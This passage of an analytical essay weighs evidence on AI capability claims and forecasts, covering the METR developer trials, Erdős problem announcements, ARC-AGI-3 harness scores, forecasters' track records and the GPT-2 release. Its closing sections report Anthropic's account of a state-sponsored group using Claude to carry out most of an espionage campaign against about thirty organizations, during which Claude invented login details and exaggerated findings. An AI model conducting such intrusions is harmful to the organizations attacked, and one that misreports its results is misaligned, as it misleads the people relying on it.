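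Some of the Apple results support him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues think this is because the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing. If so, someone who tested only Tower of Hanoi would overestimate how well the model could plan.

The same caution applies to failures. A chatbot that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" has made one error. A critic who infers that it can't handle language has to show that the error belongs to a larger class, and has to define that class in advance. Otherwise, whenever a model solves one example, the critic can dismiss it as only an example and find another. Marcus didn't tell Newton what result would count as a robust solution, so it's hard to tell in 2026 whether newer models have proved him wrong.

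A fair test of a class uses fresh problems that neither the model's makers nor its critics chose to suit themselves. Everyday work supplies many, and a month after the Apple paper, another group published a test built from such problems.

### The developers who thought they were faster

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested whether AI helped experienced programmers with their normal work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI.

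When developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had saved them 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39 percent cut, and those in machine learning had predicted 38 percent.

Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, much of it following unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing and said the result was consistent with large time savings on small new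 projects or unfamiliar code.

Anyone who said "AI slows developers down" left out most of those conditions, as METR (2025) had expected. In an essay on how it presented the trial, METR said it had considered emphasizing the developers' mistaken beliefs, because that finding had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. The slowdown was less certain, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 percent. METR still put the slowdown in its main chart, partly because its researchers could be wrong about which finding mattered more.

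That decision is a reason to trust METR. Many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry that people are unprepared for it, so the result they had just published was awkward for their own side.

The finding also kept circulating after newer tools had replaced the ones tested. On 24 July 2026, a year after the trial, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) reported it under a headline that means roughly "AI coding makes developers 19 percent less efficient". The article's summary mentions experienced open-source developers, but the headline does not. One of the 16 developers had warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that newer models already needed much less guidance and that people who cited the result three months later would be making a mistake.

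### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that the data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

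A trial can miss a large benefit from AI if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47 percent. If she leaves the tenth task out of the trial because she dreads doing it by hand, the rest take 18 hours either way, and the trial finds no benefit. One actual participant described avoiding this kind of task.

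METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18 percent for the returning developers, with a plausible range from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4 percent cut, with a range from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. Neither result rules out zero effect. Even so, Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, reported that people began to post that new research had found an 18 percent productivity boost, and pointed out that METR had called its own data too compromised to be reliable.

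METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates. That seems likely, but the argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, which the first trial gave strong reason to doubt. Developers in that trial were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest but very bad at judging how much AI helped. Some people may also refuse to work without AI because it makes work less tiring. A participant in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, which is a complaint about effort as much as speed.

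An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20 percent using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor AI. Speed is also only part of productivity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

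The trials suggest that early-2025 tools probably slowed down one group of experts working on code they knew well. Late-2025 tools probably didn't, but nobody has a good measurement of how much they helped. Developers' own impressions of the benefit are poor evidence, whether the developers love AI or have given up on it.

### Ten Erdős problems that someone had already solved

People also make too much of successes. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" there. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, instead called them "previously unsolved" in his own post (eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives both versions).

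Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). "Open" on Bloom's website meant only that he didn't know of a solution (Futurism's *Do the Math*). GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, who runs rival Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

Weil had presented a success at searching as a success at mathematics. Some of his critics then made the opposite mistake. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) treated the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". An executive's false statement about what a model did is evidence about the executive, but weak evidence about what the model or its successors can do. Finding ten solutions that a specialist had overlooked is also useful, even though it isn't what Weil claimed.

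In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample to a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In August OpenAI announced ten more results, these from GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called them "big news" and ranked them above the May result, though none had been peer reviewed. His praise is stronger evidence than OpenAI's because he had publicly corrected a false claim by the company.

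A company that announces ten solutions doesn't have to reveal how many problems it tried or what it spent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set out to supply those figures in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026). Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult, about a tenth of those still open. Models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

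GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent, and four other leading models solved none. A skeptic could fairly say that the best model in the world failed 97 percent of the time. An enthusiast could say that a machine had answered two questions, each worth a paper in a high-level journal, for under $250 apiece. Both descriptions are accurate, which is a good reason to report the number of problems and how hard they were.

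The 3 percent also depends on the budget. Epoch AI made further attempts with more money and different software, and Astra solved three more problems. Each of those solutions cost more than $300, so the benchmark would have counted it as a failure. Most attempts failed, and the computing for all of them cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Luck also mattered, because Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts and could easily have missed them with a single attempt.

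Requiring Lean makes the test harder for reasons that have little to do with finding the idea. The proof that OpenAI's model wrote in May ran to 18 pages, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to build up results that the written proof could cite. A model could therefore solve a problem with an ordinary written proof and still get no credit.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The count includes solutions found with or without AI, but many came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Within two months, the share of these problems reported as solved was 3 percent under fixed rules, 7 percent with more money and attempts, and 25 percent by anyone using any method. Someone who read the 3 percent as a lasting limit on AI would have been wrong by the end of October. But the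 25 percent isn't a score for any model, so it can't be compared with Astra's result in September.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The clearest case of a setup changing a score came two days after Epoch's announcement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, designed it to measure how well AI copes with something new.

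A harness is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and software condenses long sessions to fit within the amount of text the model can handle at once. Testers can also set how much reasoning a model does before each move.

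| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. Its best result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Most of its apparent failures to understand the games probably happened because it didn't write down the right things to remember.

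OpenAI reported Astra's 99.9 percent score in its launch announcement and said that the model had reached the top of the test. News outlets then compared that score with the 7.8 percent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested in the Standard harness, so the comparison credited Astra with an improvement that came partly from the software around it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

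In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol did much better when the harness let it keep its reasoning and condense long sessions. Tripling 7.8 percent gives about 23 percent, which is only a rough guide to how Sol would have done in the Provider Adapter harness, but it suggests that most of the rise to 99.9 percent came from a better model. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims to have raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent. If true, the harness can matter even more than the ARC Prize results suggest, but Strands Agents is advertising its own product.

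Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes, and neither is the "real" one. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a true AGI should be able to succeed in it. The Provider Adapter harness is better for predicting what a customer will get from the product. It is also arguably closer to how people play, since they remember what they were just thinking without writing it down.

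Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, should use the most capable harness that anyone could realistically build. An attacker can choose whichever harness works best, so a low score in a plain one is weak reassurance. A company that wants to know whether an agent can do its accounts should test the agent in the harness it plans to use.

ARC Prize also doesn't treat a nearly perfect score as proof of general intelligence, writing that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks. But the foundation also had to give up one of its own expectations about AI's limits, that even a model that solved the games would need many more moves than a person because it would have to explore more. Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels.

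## The record of predictions on both sides

The ARC Prize Foundation expected a model to need many more moves than a person, and that prediction failed. People could establish this without investigating the foundation's motives. An executive may predict fast progress because it attracts investors, and a critic may predict a standstill because it attracts subscribers, but anyone can check who was right once the predicted date arrives.

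### How to score a forecast

A prediction is easiest to check when it includes an event, a date and a probability. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) contains ten such predictions about what AI will be able to do by the end of the year. It gives AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each of five tasks, such as playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, and a 20 percent chance of doing each of five harder ones. If those percentages are sound, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

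The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average, over all events, of the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The table scores two invented forecasters on three invented events.

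| Event | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes 80% on a coding test this year | Happened | 95% | 0.0025 | 60% | 0.16 |
| An AI company's revenue passes $10 billion this year | Happened | 90% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Hospitals dismiss half their radiologists this year | Didn't happen | 70% | 0.49 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.17 | | 0.14 |

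Ana came closer on two of the three events, but Ben has the better score because squaring the errors penalizes a confident mistake heavily. Three events are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. If the hospitals had dismissed their radiologists, Ana would have scored 0.03 and Ben 0.44.

The Brier score also penalizes forecasters who announce probabilities they don't believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. An executive who believes an event has a 20 percent chance, but announces 60 percent to impress investors, doubles his expected score from 0.16 to 0.32. He may accept a worse score to get the investment, but with enough forecasts the exaggeration will show in his record.

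Few of the best-known predictions about AI included a probability, so most can only be judged as right or wrong.

### Predictions about what AI would not do

Gary Marcus's most famous prediction has neither a date nor a probability. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he wrote that deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He granted that larger models were becoming more fluent, but said they were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone drinking cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it, the model wrote that the drinker died.

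The forecast that AI reasoning would stop improving was wrong. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander recalls that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two, but GPT-4 could. He also says that Pinker doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and is trying to embarrass an opponent, so his selection of examples is not neutral. But he makes a good argument that, although progress will level off someday, nobody has had a convincing reason to expect it at any particular point.

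Marcus, however, told Communications of the ACM that his essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim hasn't been disproved, but because it has no date, almost nothing short of AGI could disprove it. He had already made it in an earlier paper, *Deep Learning*, where he wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall" and said he had anticipated this in 2012. He didn't say how far away the wall was or what a model would do on reaching it, so each new model could be consistent with his prediction.

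Marcus's later predictions are better because they have dates. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) said with high confidence that AGI would not arrive that year and that no system would solve more than four of ten tasks he had proposed. Jessica Taylor graded the forecast about the tasks as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus himself counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as right, but his review of the year includes matters of opinion, such as whether GPT-5 was "underwhelming". Predicting that nothing dramatic will happen within a year is also usually safe, though Elon Musk had publicly predicted the opposite.

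Marcus's record for 2026 is more mixed, as he had predicted. He expected AI to become an issue in the midterm elections for the first time, and it did. He also said that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble. Anthropic's record share offering in November 2026 makes that look wrong, although he had hedged by saying that valuations might rise before they fell.

Marcus's most useful forecast is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024 the two agreed on ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has at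 least a 91 percent chance of succeeding. Marcus only has to think the chance is lower than that, so the bet is much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved by September at "approximately zero". Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025. A panel of judges will decide the bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, where volunteers submit probabilities, gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). On the same page, they gave a 96 percent chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed feats before 2030. They evidently expected Marcus to be right about 2027 but expected AI to overcome at least some of the limits soon afterward.

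In remarks quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, Yann LeCun said that we are "never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text." A person would need 400,000 years to read what an LLM trains on. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at LeCun's estimate of about a megabyte a second through the optic nerve, has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes of visual data.

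When Lex Fridman interviewed Yann LeCun in March 2024, he objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may be more informative than a byte of visual data (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Children born blind also grow up intelligent without visual data, so the byte count can't be the whole explanation.

LeCun's claim about text has no date, and it is getting harder to test because developers now also train models on images and by trial and error. His practical examples have held up better. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he says AI can't learn to drive in 20 hours, the way a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear a table and fill the dishwasher in one attempt, the way a ten-year-old can. Two years later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person.

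In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun says he had long promoted the kind of training that LLMs use but had not expected it to succeed mainly with language.

### Predictions about what AI would soon do

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years". The New Republic includes this qualification, but people who repeat the prediction usually leave it out. The longer timeline doesn't justify his advice, because there is still no surplus of radiologists after ten years. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, the number of American medical students choosing diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024, and the country has too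 few radiologists. The young doctor writing in The New Republic knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

Hinton has conceded that he was wrong, but commentators disagree about where he went wrong. A review in the London Review of Books says that he judged the technology correctly but underestimated how hard it would be for companies to turn technical success into a working business. The New Republic denies that deep learning can do what a radiologist does. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* says that Hinton treated image analysis as if it were a radiologist's whole job, an explanation that fits both accounts.

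In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. Taylor used the later deadline, September 2025, and judged the forecast false "in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Software can produce most of the lines while people decide what to build and check that it works. Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant, so one company could reach 90 percent while most programmers were far below that. Even if AI's share reaches 90 percent after the deadline, the forecast was wrong.

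Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars both times and got no reply. He says Musk moved the date, and that Musk always errs in the direction that raises his share price. Repeated errors in one direction are better evidence of bias than a single miss, but they don't show whether the cause is salesmanship or sincere optimism.

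Most of the forecasts for 2025 that Taylor graded overestimated AI. She warns that this is partly a selection effect, because people who expect little to happen in a year rarely publish striking predictions. She also marked herself wrong for underestimating how well LLMs would handle a word puzzle.

### How much of AI 2027 has come true?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The story's overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing.

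The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Across the quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions, such as agents that impress in demonstrations but remain unreliable, were on pace.

The individual results behind this average vary widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a test of fixing real software problems would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best score was only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

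Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have given the group a score of 0.75, but seven of them were about computing power, so it averaged by category and reported the resulting lower score. It also acknowledged an error in a graph published with the scenario. Progress on the length of coding tasks was slightly faster than the group's corrected trajectory and a third slower than the trajectory on the original graph.

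At 65 percent of the predicted speed, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027 and its end from late 2027 to mid-2029. After adjusting for the slower growth it expects in computing power, the group gets mid-2028 to mid-2030. This calculation assumes that the rest of the story will happen as written, only later. But the predictions the group could grade are mostly about ordinary commercial and technical progress, while skeptics reject the surge to superintelligence, so a good grade for the 2025 predictions is weak evidence for the 2027 ones.

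### Vague terms and selective memory

"AGI", like "wall", can mean different things to different people. Taylor thinks the term is becoming less useful because some forecasters in her collection mean a system that can do every job, while others mean one that can prove theorems. A clear definition at least makes overconfidence easier to identify. David Patterson defined AGI as AI "capable of doing all jobs" and said there was "zero chance" of not reaching it by the end of 2026. If he is wrong, his forecast will get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

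Predictions of "superintelligence" are even harder to check. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, points out that nobody knows how to measure it. He also worries that governments will cut other programs in anticipation before a forecast fails.

Skeptics also make predictions that are hard to score. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, beyond what was already scary in 2025. Readers could already disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face proved this wrong, depending on whether they found the attack frightening or blamed it on careless engineers.

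People also remember the predictions that suit them. Marcus's *Nautilus* essay opens with Hinton on radiologists, and Alexander quotes Marcus on trophies. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in a 2021 post about the next five years, then lists Kokotajlo's errors. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The post may well have been impressive, but anyone judging his method would also want to see the forgotten posts by people who tried the same thing and failed.

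### What panels of forecasters missed

Panels avoid some of this selection because everybody answers the same questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey about AI progress by the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

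| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, where experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
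| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These enthusiasts' forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. So one year's test scores gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the next decade.

Other panels have erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with unusually good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Metaculus users overestimated progress that spring. They expected the top score on an index that combines many benchmarks to reach 164 by the end of April, but it reached 159.

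Some of Metaculus's dates for general AI have also moved later. In July 2026, its users expected a "weakly general" system in August 2028 and a fully general one in October 2032. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, meaning a system better than nearly all professionals at every job that isn't mainly physical. That date assumes AGI arrives this century.

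AI can improve faster on benchmarks than a forecaster expected, and she can still push her date for AGI later. Suppose she thinks AGI needs ten abilities and expected AI to have four by now. If it has five, she underestimated progress. She may still choose a later date if she has learned that the last two, perhaps reliability and learning on the job, are harder than she thought. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil doesn't have to expect slow progress on benchmarks, because he can doubt that they measure what matters.

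Forecasters also started from different expectations. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025 because it had expected extremely fast progress. A panel that had expected slow progress could be surprised by how fast the same year's progress was.

### Do industry insiders predict better?

After Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argued in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that people who build AI have no special insight into its future. The summary under his headline says that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but thinks Hubinger had no basis for his estimate. He also cites Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which he says dismays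 people who develop drugs.

Ball gives examples from only one side. To show that insiders are less reliable, he would need to compare them with outsiders on the same questions. Outsiders have a poor record too. Marcus and Pinker doubted that models would keep getting much smarter, but the models did. Insiders also disagree with one another. LeCun, for example, doubted LLMs while he ran AI research at Meta.

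In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania says he thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but those who predicted it would transform the world have yet to be proved right. He asks where the growth and the job losses are. The individual forecasts mostly fit this pattern. Hinton knew much more about neural networks than about radiologists' daily work. Hassabis's forecast about disease depends on clinical trials and drug approval as well as on AI. Amodei's forecast about code is an exception, because programming is his own industry's work.

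Ball is probably right that insiders deserve little extra trust when they talk about hospitals or the economy. He is less convincing about what the next models will be able to do, since insiders see those models first. Whether a warning of extinction is right depends on what future systems can do and on whether companies and governments keep control of them. Experience of training models prepares people much better to judge the first question than the second.

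### From capability errors to danger claims

A poor record of predicting AI capabilities is a good reason to adjust the dates in a forecaster's warning. If progress has come at 65 percent of the speed they predicted, the progress they expect within ten years should take about 15. That gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Likewise, skeptics who feel safe because they think AI will never be able to do some particular thing should feel less safe after several such claims have failed.

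No forecast of extinction can be scored in time to be useful. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If humanity survives the next decade, a forecaster who had put the chance of extinction in that time at 10 percent gets a Brier score of 0.01, and one who had said 1 percent gets 0.0001. Both scores are close to zero, which is perfect, though the estimates differ tenfold and might justify very different laws.

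Forecasts about smaller steps toward danger are easier to check, but they can still be hard to judge. Brundage said in 2025 that AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths would probably arrive that year. Taylor marked this as likely false because she saw no strong sign of it, but a system can have a dangerous ability without anyone using it. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly noted that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

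The survey that Epoch AI scored included three questions about danger with both probabilities and outcomes. They asked forecasters for the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models during 2025 in each of three areas. The median forecast was 60 percent for cyberattacks, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three ratings went up, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Three related questions are weak evidence, and OpenAI sets its own ratings. But these forecasters were much more worried about AI than most people, and they still underestimated how soon OpenAI would judge that its models could help someone build such a weapon.

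## Warnings compared with what happened

When OpenAI raises the risk rating of one of its own models, outsiders mostly have to take its word. They had more evidence in four other cases, where an AI company warned about a particular model or reported an attack and others tried to check the claim.

### GPT-2 and the false alarm of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It released a small version but withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. News outlets soon described the model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI had been less certain, calling its decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong.

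Some researchers called the announcement hype. Anima Anandkumar, then at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Her complaint about reproduction was sound, because nobody outside OpenAI could measure the danger of a model they couldn't run.

OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases left time to study the risks and benefits of each size. In the table, parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. The scores come from a survey in which Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10.

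| Version | Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | February | 124 million | Not given |
| Medium | May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| Large | August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| Extra-large | November | 1.56 billion | 6.91 |

The last version was twice the size of the one before, but people found its writing only slightly more credible. So by November, withholding that version protected the public from very little that OpenAI hadn't already released.

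In August OpenAI had said it might change its plan to release the full model if a research partner found something worrying or if people used the 774-million-parameter version maliciously. Its partners did find some cause for concern, as researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing.

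GPT-2 became the standard example of a false alarm because the story is simple. OpenAI said the model might be too risky to share, released it nine months later, and nothing terrible happened. The story also involves some of the people in today's dispute. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time, and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, ran its policy work.

As far as anyone can tell, the alarm about GPT-2 itself was false, although OpenAI conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat, and spammers have no reason to disclose which software they use. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model probably doesn't explain the apparent lack of harm, because other people could already build similar models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recounts that several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced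 that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI but later changed his mind. Two graduate students at Brown University published theirs in August.

The warning was more accurate about what later models would make possible. OpenAI had expected misuse to become more likely as the models' writing became more reliable, and in 2024 it reported closing accounts that covert propaganda campaigns had used to write posts and comments. The GPT-2 case is a good reason to doubt a company that says its new model is too risky to release, but it doesn't justify assuming that every future model will be safe enough to release.

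### The espionage report that nobody could check

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an event, which should be easier to verify than a prediction. Anthropic said that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of decisions. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had sometimes invented login details or exaggerated its findings.

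Yann LeCun was guessing at motive when he told an alarmed American senator that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture. Security researchers had a narrower and better objection, that Anthropic had published nothing they could use to check the story. A company that reports an attack usually lists indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other organizations can search their own records for them. Anthropic listed none and didn't name the targets. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, took the omission as a sign that the company didn't want anyone to challenge it.

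Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold details, such as protecting the victims. But because only Anthropic had the records, readers could not catch even simple mistakes. Anthropic first wrote that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original rate was hundreds of times too high.

Anthropic had reasons both to publicize the campaign and to keep quiet about it. It presented the campaign as support for its recent argument that AI had reached an inflection point in cybersecurity, and it encouraged defenders to use AI too, which would help its sales. But a company that advertises its care about safety gains little from announcing that spies have used its product.

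No outside investigator appears to have published an account based on Anthropic's records. In September 2026 Anthropic issued another report on misuse, which Malpedia, a German library of research on hacking, indexes under 37 group labels. Those cases also come from Anthropic, so they don't corroborate the first one. Independent tests in 2026 showed that AI models could carry out attacks of roughly this kind. The tests make Anthropic's account more plausible than it was in November 2025, but they can't show that the attack happened as described.

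### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders had a better chance to check Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that only selected partners would get access, so that they could repair their software first. Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", and critics without a competing product were also suspicious.

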